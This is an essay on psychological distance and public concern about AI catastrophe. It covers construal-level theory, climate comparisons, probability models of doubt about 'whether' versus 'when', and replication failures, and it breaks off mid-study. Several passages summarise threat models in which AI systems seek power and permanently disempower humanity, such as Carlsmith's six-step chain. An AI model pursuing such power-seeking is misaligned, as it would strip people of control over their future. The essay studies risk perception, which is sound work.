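# Hypothetical Distance: Doubt About Whether AI Catastrophe Will Happen, and What It Means for Public Concern

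## The four kinds of psychological distance and the claim about AI

Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. An event can feel distant in four ways: it may lie far in the past or future, happen in a remote place, happen to people one has little to do with, or might not happen at all. Psychologists call this last kind hypothetical distance, or hypotheticality. They have applied psychological distance to self-control, negotiation and moral judgement, and climate researchers have used it to explain why people who worry about global warming often do little about it.

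The same idea suggests that doubt about whether AI will ever cause human extinction keeps public concern about it low, much as distance in time supposedly kept concern about climate change low.

### Distance from the self

Yaacov Trope of New York University and Nira Liberman of Tel Aviv University developed construal-level theory. Their early papers dealt only with distance in time. In 2008, they extended the theory to all four kinds of distance in a paper in *Science*, and their *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) gave a much fuller account.

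Trope and Liberman begin from the fact that people directly experience only what is happening to them here and now. People have to construct everything else in their minds, from memory, prediction, or guesses about other people and about things that might have been. Trope and Liberman treat all of this as crossing psychological distance, which they measure from the self in the here and now. An event can be distant in when it happens, where it happens, whom it happens to, and whether it happens at all.

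A flood feels nearer if it is due next week rather than in fifty years (temporal distance), if it threatens one's own town rather than a coast on another continent (spatial distance), if the people in its path are family rather than strangers (social distance), and if forecasters give it a 90% chance rather than 1% (hypothetical distance).

Hypotheticality covers two easily confused contrasts, between the real and the imagined and between the probable and the improbable. A tiger in the jungle may be unlikely, or a frightened traveller may have only imagined it. Both contrasts are relevant to AI catastrophe, which popular films have depicted for decades. Trope and Liberman also suggest that hypotheticality is perhaps the least prominent of the four kinds of distance and the one people acquire last. *Construing hypotheticals* (2024) examines how it resembles and differs from the other kinds,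 and why it is hard to manipulate in experiments.

### Abstract and concrete pictures

Construal level theory is named for the way people construe, or picture, an event. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) give an everyday example in *Climate Change From a Distance*. Someone thinking about their long-term health is likely to think "exercise regularly", while someone thinking about the coming days is more likely to think "go for a run before work". The long-term thought keeps the purpose but leaves out practical details such as the shoes and the route.

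Dropping the details makes sense when planning far ahead. Rain or a sore ankle may rule out a particular run a year from now, but neither is likely to change the general aim of staying fit, so the aim is more useful to keep in mind. Trope and Liberman add that people habitually picture distant events abstractly, even when they know the details perfectly well and have no reason to expect them to change.

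The influence also runs the other way. An abstract description brings to mind instances spread more widely over times, places, people and possibilities, so thinking abstractly about an event should make it feel further off and less likely. This could matter a good deal for AI. "Loss of human control over the future" is a very abstract description, with no place, date or people. If Trope and Liberman are right, some of the doubt people feel on reading such a phrase comes from its abstractness.

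The theory describes how distance changes which features of an event matter to people. It does not claim that people care less about distant things. At a distance, people attend more to how desirable an outcome is and less to how convenient it would be to bring about. Their stated intentions follow their values more closely, and they think of more arguments for a proposed action and fewer against it. On this reasoning, a person who values the survival of humanity might care about extinction more steadily because it is remote.

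Trope and Liberman do say that distance can lead to inaction, because distant outcomes usually depend less on what a person does today. A student whose exam is months away can skip an evening's study and make it up later, and a stranger whom one person fails to help may find help elsewhere. The student may want to pass as much as on the eve of the exam and still study less. Similarly, someone could think an AI catastrophe would be as bad as anything could be, leave preventing it to others or to later years, and look indifferent in a survey about what they are prepared to do.

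### How one kind of distance affects another

Since all four kinds of distance start from the same point, Trope and Liberman expect them to be connected in the mind, so that a cue about one shifts the others. Their example is the phrase "a long time ago, in a ... place", which most people would complete with "far away" rather than "nearby". People also tend to expect improbable things to happen to other people, elsewhere, at some other time. More generally, according to *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance*, people infer that anything far in one way will be far in the others.

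The step from near to far seems larger than an equal step from far to farther, and this may hold across different kinds of distance as well as within one. Suppose two people hear that experts have moved the expected date of a disaster from 2070 to 2040. The news should make the disaster feel a good deal closer to the person who was sure it would happen. It should make less difference to the person who thought it would probably never happen, because the disaster already felt remote. In 2010, Trope and Liberman called the question of how different distances combine important but unexplored.

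The theory itself is still being tested. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues organised a registered report, a study whose design a journal reviews before the data are collected. It involves many laboratories and was designed to repeat two of the founding experiments, on time and on space, and to run two more on social and hypothetical distance.

### What climate researchers made of it

Climate change seemed to fit the theory well. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, describe a public that had traditionally thought of the risks as falling on other people, in other countries, in future generations. They credit the psychologist Taciano Milfont with observing that climate change seems distant in all four ways at once. This suggested that if distance kept people from acting, campaigners might encourage action by making climate change seem more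 real, local, relevant and immediate.

Wang and colleagues propose that people who see climate change as distant construe it abstractly and therefore vaguely, which makes it hard to think of anything specific to do. Spence and colleagues were more cautious about the direction of the effect, because two theories made opposite predictions. Construal level theory implied that people who see climate change from a distance would act more in line with their values. Goal-setting theory, which holds that people achieve more when given specific targets than when told to do their best, implied that closeness would help. They surveyed the British public partly to see which theory fitted.

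The idea has since spread to other policy risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same four distances to cuts in science funding and attacks on satellites. They argue that people may not support protection against a harm they have never experienced, and that by the time the harm arrives it may be too late to prevent it. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody could experience it and then vote differently.

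### The claim about AI, in five premises

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, that AI causes. Permanence is central to this definition. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, traces the reasoning to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought going from 99 per cent to everyone was worse than going from peace to 99 per cent. Researchers who agree with him point out that survivors could recover, and that the future lost through extinction might have been very long and very good. The definition therefore leaves out job losses, deepfakes, a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and even a very destructive cyberattack from which society would rebuild. It also sets no date, so a catastrophe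 in 2030 and one in 2130 both count.

The claim about such a catastrophe comes apart into five premises.

1. Public concern about AI catastrophe is lower than it should be.
2. Felt distance is part of the reason.
3. For climate change, distance in time was the main kind of distance.
4. For AI catastrophe, doubt about whether it will happen is the main kind.
5. The two cases therefore call for different diagnoses and different remedies.

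No published work appears to argue for all five together. The combination is a hypothesis, and its parts come from people who were mostly arguing about other things.

Campaigners come closest to claiming that public concern is too low. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation and other policy and campaign groups, complain that years of prominent warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. They want people to press governments for regulation. Their complaint is mainly about salience, which is how high people rank an issue among all problems when unprompted. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk, and it can be high even where salience is low.

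The words "than it should be" also need a standard, which people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the view that people do not grasp the danger at a gut level and that the lack of any past catastrophe makes them complacent, so the problem worsens while the possible solutions run out. It also records the opposite view that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to fear something they have no good reason to expect. Anyone who accepts the second view will think the public worries too much, and so will see no shortfall in concern for the remaining premises to explain.

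A few writers attribute low concern to felt distance, though they seldom use the term. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction warnings fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapidly accelerating AI seems unrealistic to them. They also engage poorly with information unconnected to their own experience, and an AI takeover is abstract and unprecedented. Only this last explanation is close to psychological distance. The avoidance of death is a rival explanation, since people who push a thought away because it frightens them may feel that the danger is all too near. Schubert had raised distance by name in 2019, but only as a research question about whether people think differently about the long-term future because it is so far away.

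The premise about climate change and time has the least support. Spence and colleagues do give reasons why time should matter. Action on climate change requires sacrifices now for benefits much later, and people discount later benefits steeply. But in the same passage they note that the benefits are also uncertain, and they treat time and uncertainty as separate dimensions to be measured separately. They do not rank time first, and the contrast with AI depends on that ranking.

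The case for putting doubt first among the four kinds of distance for AI is that extinction would happen everywhere and to everyone. People can easily think of rising seas as a problem for other countries or other kinds of people, but extinction leaves little room for that thought. They can still doubt that it will happen soon, or that it will happen at all. Some of the best-known warnings place the danger within a few years, including the scenario *AI 2027*, which Trippenbach and colleagues discuss. A reader who finds that scenario remote is more likely to doubt that it will happen than to think it is many years away.

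Trippenbach and colleagues also ask why the 1983 television film *The Day After* could stir the public about nuclear war, another existential threat that is hard to imagine. They answer that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that millions of people remembered the bombing of others in the Second World War. The public did not have to be persuaded that such a thing could happen. No comparable AI disaster has happened, and accepting the danger is for most people what Trippenbach and colleagues call "a leap of faith". Existing stories about AI may make matters worse, since films about heroes and killer robots encourage audiences to treat the whole subject as fiction. In Trope and Liberman's terms, this makes AI catastrophe hypothetically distant in both senses, as something imagined and as something improbable.

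This argument rests on plausibility, and it is incomplete because felt distance is subjective. A person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think of it as a matter for their great-grandchildren or for people in California. Only a study that measured all four kinds of distance for AI catastrophe could show which matters most.

If doubt is the main kind of distance, the remedy that climate campaigners favoured, making the danger feel closer in time or place, would do little. Someone who thinks a catastrophe will not happen needs a reason to believe it could. Trippenbach and colleagues instead recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships, because they expect pressure to regulate those harms to reduce the larger risk as well. That may be good politics, but it does not reduce people's doubt about extinction.

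The last premise also fits poorly with the theory that supplies its terms. It requires the kinds of distance to be separate enough that a remedy for one fails on another. Trope and Liberman expect them to change together, and say they may be to some extent interchangeable. If that is right, a vivid and local account of an AI disaster set next year would make the disaster feel more likely as well as sooner, and campaigners could use the climate remedy after all. Whether they should is a harder question, because a story that makes an event feel more likely without giving evidence for it helps people whose doubts are too strong but misleads those whose doubts are sound.

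## Doubt about whether, doubt about when, and other kinds of uncertainty

People dismiss warnings about AI catastrophe for different reasons. Some think it is unlikely, some have no idea how likely it is, and some expect it to happen long after they die. Others suspect it would be less terrible than the warnings suggest, or find the subject too much like a film to take seriously. Campaigners who hope to change these people's minds need to know which doubt they are addressing, because evidence that settles one may not affect another.

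Hypothetical distance is how much more remote an event feels because a person doubts it will happen. We can gauge it by imagining that the person becomes certain of the event, while its date, place and victims stay the same, and asking how much nearer it would feel. For example, a farmer may think there is a one in ten chance that the dam above his valley will fail next spring, and seldom think about it. If he would pack tonight on learning that the failure was certain, his calm comes mostly from doubt about whether the dam will fail. By contrast, if he were calm about a dam that was certain to fail in 2150, that calm would come from distance in time.

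Psychologists use the term more loosely, so it can refer to an event's probability as well as to a feeling. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*, treated probability itself as a psychological distance, and compared people told that an event was likely with people told that it was unlikely.

### Low credence and the feeling of unreality

A credence is a probability and hypothetical distance is a feeling, so an event can have a low credence without feeling remote. A parent who hears that her child has a 5% chance of a dangerous illness will probably think of little else. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, took a similar attitude to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans at about 5%, and called it "disturbingly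 substantive". He chose 2070 partly to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the argument was right.

*Construing hypotheticals*, by Grinfeld, Wakslak, Trope and Liberman, may help to explain why a low probability does not always make an event feel distant. In six studies with 1,605 participants, people chose more abstract descriptions for more hypothetical actions only when they compared them with less hypothetical ones. If people think about AI catastrophe the same way, a probability of 5% may not make it feel distant until they compare it with something more likely.

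A danger can also feel unreal to someone who gives it a high probability. A software engineer might tell a pollster that there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime, and add that it all sounds like science fiction. Her estimate is four times Carlsmith's, yet the danger seems much less real to her than to him. Persuading her to say 30% might not change how she lives. Conversely, a danger can feel real to a teenager who cannot sleep after a film about killer robots, even if he knows that nothing of the kind will happen.

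Researchers can ask about likelihood and realism separately. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a climate experiment in which participants rated how likely two possible futures were and, on a different scale, how realistic the future scenario seemed. A survey about AI that asked both questions could distinguish the engineer from someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

Sometimes, though, a feeling of unreality is a reason for doubt. Carlsmith says his own scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He says he tried, hazily, to allow for this in his probabilities. The engineer has not made this adjustment. She should lower her 20% if she thinks the resemblance to fiction is evidence against the scenario, and otherwise take that figure more seriously than she does.

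### Not knowing what probability to give

Ambiguity means not knowing what probability to give, which is different from knowing that the probability is low. Suppose two neighbours each tell a pollster that the chance of AI catastrophe this century is 5%. One has read about it for months and would defend her estimate. The other gave a number only because he was asked, and could as easily have said 1% or 40%. If a scientist they both trust puts the chance at 30%, he will probably accept that figure, while she will want to see the argument. He has not judged the catastrophe unlikely, so if he shows little interest in the risk, it would be a mistake to attribute this to doubt about whether it will happen.

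People who have no idea often say "fifty-fifty". Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 American students problems about searching a desk for a letter and waiting for a late bus. Each problem gave the starting probability, but ten students fell back on one half anyway. One explained that the bus would either come or not. Konold had found earlier that some people think a question about probability is asking them to predict what will happen, and use 50% to say that they can't. A 50% answer in a survey about AI might therefore come from someone who thinks human extinction is as likely as not, or from someone who has never considered it.

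Asking people how confident they are helps to separate their estimate of the risk from how sure they are of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, where the organisers asked the audience for a probability and their confidence in it. The median probability rose from 50% to 70%, and confidence rose too. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.29, so many people must have become more confident without changing their estimate much, or the reverse. The organisers had asked about AI "developed unimpeded", which removes one reason to doubt that a catastrophe will happen, the expectation that governments or companies will step in. An audience member could therefore say 70% and still think a catastrophe unlikely in practice.

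### Doubt about how bad it would be

Spence and colleagues found that 70% of their British respondents were uncertain what the effects of climate change would be, while far fewer doubted that it was happening. When they tried to build a single scale of doubt, they left out the answers about effects because these fitted so poorly with the rest. Uncertainty about effects is easy to mistake for doubt about whether climate change is happening. In the letters experiment, the only item measuring hypothetical distance was "I am uncertain what the effects of climate change will be in 2050". A climate scientist could strongly agree with that statement, and would then score as though climate change seemed hypothetical to her.

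Which kind of doubt a person has about AI depends on how the event is worded. Someone may be sure that AI systems will one day take control from humans, but unsure whether people would be worse off. If asked about an AI takeover, they are unsure only how bad it would be. They doubt whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all, because a catastrophe has to be permanent and severe, and a takeover that left people no worse off would not count. Carlsmith treats this doubt as a separate step, putting the chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, though he says he has not thought about it very much.

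### Doubt about when

Doubt about whether and doubt about when can produce the same probability, and a simple formula shows how:

P(by year t) = q(1 − e^(−ht))

Here q is the chance that the event can happen at all. If it can, h is the yearly hazard, roughly the chance that it happens in any one year, given that it has not happened already. If the event can happen and the hazard stays constant, the chance that it does not happen within t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it does happen in that time, and multiplying by q allows for the possibility that it cannot.

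Person A is sure the catastrophe can happen but expects an average wait of about 950 years. Person B thinks it probably cannot happen, but that if it can, the average wait is 20 years.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it can happen at all (q) | 100% | 10% |
| Yearly hazard if it can (h) | 0.00105 | 0.05 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 4% |
| Chance within 100 years | 10% | 10% |
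| q after 20 quiet years | 100% | 4% |
| Chance within the 100 years after that | 10% | 4% |

A and B would give similar answers about the coming century, but B has about four times as much reason to worry about the next decade, even though B is the one who doubts that a catastrophe is possible.

They also learn different things from a period in which nothing happens. B thought it 90% likely that catastrophe was impossible, which guarantees 20 quiet years, and 10% likely that it was possible, in which case the chance of 20 quiet years is 37%. The chance that catastrophe was possible and the 20 years would still be quiet was therefore 3.7%, so after those years B's new q is 3.7 out of 93.7, or about 4%. Person A has no doubt about whether catastrophe is possible, and the quiet years don't create any. A's hazard is so low that A expected 20 quiet years with 98% confidence, and A's estimate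 for the next century is the same as before.

Quiet years are therefore evidence about whether the catastrophe can happen, but they give A no evidence about when, provided A is also sure of the yearly hazard. If A were unsure whether that hazard was 0.002 or 0.0001, 20 quiet years would favour the lower figure, but only slightly, because both make 20 safe years very likely.

A quiet year is also evidence only if the catastrophe could have happened in that year. The formula assumes a constant hazard, which fits AI poorly, because no computer in 1990 could have caused such a catastrophe. If B thinks the danger begins when someone builds systems capable of overpowering humanity, then B should learn nothing from the quiet decades before that, and q should still be 10% on the day someone builds them. People who cite the lack of any AI disaster so far, and people who reply that this proves nothing,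 may just disagree about whether the dangerous period has begun.

The pattern changes again when there is a deadline. In Falk and colleagues' bus problem, a tourist knows that 60% of routes are still running, and that a running bus will come at some point in the next half-hour. After 25 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come at all has dropped to 20%. The chance that it will come in the next five minutes has doubled, from 10% to 20%, because only one interval is left. Similarly, if someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and must come within 15 years if it comes at all, ten years without one would reduce the 10% to under 4% while slightly raising the chance for the following year. *hope function*, an online note that introduces a transcript of the chapter, applies the same reasoning to checking each year whether anyone has created AI. Its writer thinks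 this answers a common jeer at past technological forecasts. A forecaster may well lose confidence in an invention overall and still have good reason to expect it any day.

Few people do these sums correctly. None of the 61 students gave the right set of numbers for either problem. Many thought that the starting probability could not change, and one wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others subtracted a fixed amount for each empty drawer, so they gave up hope too quickly. When Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with two locked drawers to represent the other places the letter could be, a third of a new group got the answer right, but none of them could then solve the bus problem. People are unlikely to do better with AI, so some will probably treat uneventful years as no evidence at all, and others will give them far too much weight.

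News about timing also affects A and B differently. If experts persuaded both that the hazard was twice what they had thought, A's estimate for the century would rise from 10% to 19%. B's could not exceed 10%, however soon the danger came, because B would still see a 90% chance that there is no danger. Evidence that raised B's q to 50% would raise B's estimate for the next ten years from 4% to 20%.

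### When a question about timing ends in "never"

Pollsters often mix the two doubts in one question by asking when an event will happen and listing "never" as the last answer, as Spence and colleagues did for the effects of climate change in Britain. Someone who chooses "never" expresses doubt about whether the event will happen and gives no opinion on when. A researcher who then numbers the answers in order of distance treats that person as expecting the event slightly later than someone who chose "beyond the next 100 years".

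The effect on a survey about AI could be large. Given the same list of answers, A would choose "beyond the next 100 years" and B would choose "never". These answers would be next to each other, even though A is sure that the catastrophe can happen and B is 90% sure that it cannot.

Changes of mind would be even more misleading. Suppose a third person shares B's view of the hazard and her q rises from 40% to 60%. At 40%, "never" is her best answer, since the catastrophe is more likely not to happen. At 60%, the chance that it has happened passes one half after about 36 years, so she moves to "in the next 50 years", the middle of the list. A chart of the results would seem to show the danger getting closer, although she had not changed her mind about timing.

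Two questions would avoid this, one asking whether the event will ever happen and the other asking when, if it does. Asking for the chance that it happens within 10 years and within 100 years would also distinguish A from B.

### Chains of conditions

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people who try to estimate the chance of one usually break it into the steps that would lead to it. A short version has three steps: someone builds AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity, those systems have harmful aims, and every attempt to correct them fails. A person who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. She can consistently believe that each step is more likely than not and that the catastrophe is unlikely.

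Carlsmith's argument has six steps. He estimates the probability of each step assuming that all the steps above it are true, and the last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
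| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a similar sequence but sets no date, saying only that the systems will arrive in the "not-too-distant future". Carlsmith's date matters because it brings some doubt about when into his first step. Someone certain that developers would build such systems by 2070 could remove the 65% for that step, and the other five steps would multiply to about 8%.

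The table also shows that people can doubt whether a catastrophe will happen for very different reasons. One person may expect the systems never to be built, while another may expect them soon but trust engineers to make them safe. Both could put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. A demonstration of a highly capable AI system would weaken the first person's doubt but probably not the second person's trust in engineers.

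The usual objection to such chains is that they make almost anything look unlikely. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online encyclopedia entry, is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while betting markets put it at 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, that he and his colleagues had "basically" got the race wrong.

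One unlikely win does not prove that the method is biased, and Arbital allows that Silver may have been right to start with a low number. Its more serious criticism is that he did not revise his picture of the race enough when he imagined Trump passing the early stages. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that the person with three 60% steps is undecided between two views, which she thinks equally likely. On one, AI is an ordinary technology and each step has a 30% chance. On the other, AI is unusually powerful and hard to control, and each step has a 90% chance. Each step taken alone then has a 60% chance, but the chance of all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is about 38%, well above the 22% she would get by multiplying 60% three times. If the first step happens, she should lean towards the view that AI is hard to control and raise the second step to 75%. If that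 happens too, she should raise the third to 84%.

People also dislike giving very high probabilities. Ten steps at a cautious 80% each multiply to about 11%, so a sceptic can get a low answer just by splitting the story into more steps. Carlsmith discusses both problems and points out that using fewer steps has the opposite danger of hiding how many things must happen.

A chain can also leave out other paths to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

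*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two routes in its formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Both routes begin with the arrival of transformative AI (p₁) and an AI takeover (p₂). The AI may then be badly aligned with human interests (p₃), or it may be well aligned but impossible to correct (p₄). If the four values were 70%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the first route would have a probability of 8.4% and the second 3.9%, so someone who considered only bad alignment would miss almost a third of the total.

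The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that adding more routes to catastrophe can inflate the total estimate. If 2% is the smallest chance a person feels comfortable giving, ten far-fetched routes will come to nearly 20%. Routes can also overlap, so simply adding their probabilities counts some outcomes twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) avoids double counting by dividing existential outcomes into those that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. No outcome can be in both groups, so the two probabilities can be added even when their causes are connected.

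Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Arbital quotes, thinks nobody should multiply stages. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, disagrees. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he had made each probability depend on the earlier ones, and that he knew of only one plausible route to revival. He admits it is hard to imagine surprising early steps vividly enough. But he says businesses often multiply through the steps that lead a visitor to buy something, and get much better results than by guessing the final figure. The comparison is weaker for AI catastrophe, because a business can measure each step from its past customers, while Carlsmith had to estimate every percentage using his own judgement.

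## What experiments show about how people treat unlikely events

Carlsmith's six steps end in a probability of 5%. Psychologists often use 5% as their example of an unlikely event and 95% as their example of a likely one. Some experiments test whether a low probability makes people picture an event as if from a distance, as construal level theory predicts. Other studies have found that people often give small chances of losing money or feeling pain more weight than is justified.

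### How people picture unlikely events

In 2006 Wakslak and colleagues published seven experiments on whether people picture unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. In one, 39 students at New York University read a flyer for a research assistant job, which involved dropping a book in front of people and recording whether they picked it up. Half the students read that roughly 95% of those who signed up would get the job, and the other half that roughly 5% would. At the end of the session, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them to choose a description of the work. Three quarters of the students with a good chance chose "dropping a book in front of participants", while 58% of those with a poor chance chose "conducting helping behavior research". The two groups had been about equally willing to sign up, so the students with a poor chance don't seem to have lost interest.

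The other experiments looked for different signs of abstract thinking.

| Task | Participants | Result when unlikely | Result when likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort objects for imagined events, such as a yard sale, into groups | 95 | 6.2 groups | 6.9 groups |
| Rate how well odd examples fit a category, such as a purse as clothing | 52 | 4.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Press a key whenever one action in a film ends and another begins | 21 | 15 segments | 49 segments |
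| Name objects hidden in "snowy" pictures | 34 | 6.5 out of 12 | 5.2 out of 12 |
| Spot the missing detail in pictures | 34 | 17.2 out of 30 | 19.6 out of 30 |
| Unscramble phrases about low or high odds, then choose descriptions of everyday actions | 26 | 17.0 abstract choices out of 25 | 12.8 abstract choices out of 25 |

All the differences are in the direction the theory predicts. The two picture tasks help to answer the objection that people just make less effort with events they don't expect. Abstract thinking should make someone better at recognising an object from fragments, but worse at noticing that a man's watch has no band. Less effort could explain the poor scores on missing details, but it would not make anyone better at recognising objects.

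The events in the experiments were mostly pleasant or neutral, and the worst were a friend's flu and rain on a camping trip. None was a disaster, and the experimenters did not ask how much the events worried people.

### Choices, reaction times and estimates

A low probability might also change what people choose. In *Probability as a psychological distance*, Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007) distinguished between how desirable an outcome is and how easy it is to obtain. For example, someone might have to choose between several free CDs from an inconvenient shop and one free CD from a shop nearby. People with little chance of winning chose mainly by desirability, while people who expected to win gave more weight to convenience.

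Choices like these have other explanations, as Wakslak and colleagues acknowledged. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in 2001 that people give more weight to a small chance of something exciting than to an equally small chance of something dull. That alone would make the more desirable prize attractive when the odds are poor, regardless of how people picture it.

A more recent experiment found no effect of probability on choices. Li and Chu (2024), in *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing*, asked Chinese students to choose between a smaller bonus soon and a larger one later, such as 450 yuan at once or 600 yuan in a month. Of 80 students, half read that they had a 90% chance of receiving the bonus, and half that they had a 10% chance. Those with a 90% chance chose the smaller, sooner bonus 63% of the time, and those with a 10%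 chance chose it 61% of the time. Moving the whole lottery a month into the future reduced such choices from 78% to 53%, and choosing for a stranger reduced them from 69% to 55%.

The students' lack of response to probability is surprising because a 10% chance felt distant. In a pre-test, 114 people rated it about as distant as a lottery a month away. With only 40 students in each group, Li and Chu could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the effect of delay.

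This matters to the comparison between AI and climate change because some researchers think that doubt and delay are fundamentally the same. Rachlin, Raineri and Cross suggested in 1991 that people treat a chance as a gamble they can repeat until they win. A 5% chance would then feel like a wait of 20 rounds on average. Other researchers think that probability is more basic, and that people care less about future events because they are less sure they will happen. On either view, doubt about AI should have much the same effect as distance in time from climate change, but if the Chinese students were typical, it does not.

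In 2007, Yoav Bar-Anan, Nira Liberman, Yaacov Trope and Daniel Algom used a version of the Stroop task to test whether people link distance in space with distance in time, social distance and unlikelihood. In the original task, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading the word. In the 2007 version, participants saw photographs of landscapes with an arrow pointing to a near or distant spot. The arrow carried a word that suggested closeness, such as "tomorrow", "we" or "sure", or distance, such as "year", "others" or "maybe". People generally responded faster when the word matched the place, for instance when "others" was on an arrow pointing to a far hill, which suggests that they connect the kinds of distance without trying.

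The evidence was weakest for hypotheticality, which was tested with words like "sure" and "maybe". *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the results and reported that all eight experiments on time, space and social distance had found significant associations. Of the three experiments on hypotheticality, two found significant associations, and the third failed to replicate one of them.

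Trope and Liberman's suggestion that thinking abstractly makes events seem less likely also has some support. In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (2009), Wakslak and Trope reported that people prompted to think abstractly judged events less likely than people prompted to think concretely, even when the exercise used to prompt them was unrelated to the events.

A reader who finds "loss of human control" unlikely because the phrase is abstract may still be right. A step-by-step account might raise her estimate, but a detailed story can't be more probable than the outcome it leads to, even if it feels more convincing, because each added detail also has to be true.

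### Repeating the experiments

In a 2015 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Soderberg and colleagues estimated that a change in probability shifted how abstractly people thought by about half a standard deviation. That is a medium-sized effect by psychologists' usual standards, and about as large as the effects of time, space and social distance. But only eight of the 310 results they collected concerned probability, and seven of those came from the 2006 paper by Wakslak and colleagues, so the meta-analysis was hardly an independent check on that paper.

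In 2020, Calderon and colleagues repeated two of the seven experiments in Sweden with much larger samples. In the film experiment, 115 people learned that they had a 5% or a 95% chance of doing a task themselves, then watched a woman do it by folding papers and drawing shapes. Those with the low chance divided the film into slightly more segments than the others, 6.8 against 6.1, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The data were more than nine times as likely if probability had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

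The Swedish team had to make a new film because the original no longer existed. One of the original researchers judged the new film very similar, but people divided it into far fewer segments than the original participants had, and having fewer places to press the key makes a difference harder to detect. The picture experiment avoided this problem because it used the same two tests as Wakslak's team. In it, 120 people tried both tests, with a 95% chance of having to do one of them later and a 5% chance of having to do the other. They clearly understood the odds, but did no better on the test they were unlikely to have to do.

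Calderon and colleagues also found that five of the seven significant results on probability in the older studies had p-values between 0.025 and 0.05. If an effect is real, most significant results should fall well below 0.05, the usual threshold for reporting a finding. The pattern suggests that researchers published only the experiments that worked, or tried several analyses until one did. When Calderon and colleagues added their own experiments and adjusted for results that seemed to be missing, the estimated effect halved to 0.25, with a margin of error that reached down to zero. They advised against treating likelihood as a psychological distance until it had been tested further.

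Other reanalyses reached similar conclusions for all four kinds of distance. In 2024 Maier and colleagues applied newer corrections for publication bias to Soderberg's data and estimated that distance has almost no effect on how abstractly people think. They also found far more positive results in the literature than experiments of their size should have produced. Wang and colleagues had earlier found no relationship between distance and abstract thinking in any of their three Australian studies of climate change.

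The largest test so far is a registered report, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026), which covered all four kinds of distance with 11,775 participants from 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. For probability, 2,936 people imagined that a friend had asked for help with moving house, but that the move depended on the friend getting a new job. The friend thought the chance of getting it was either 95% or 5%. Participants then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of nine related actions.

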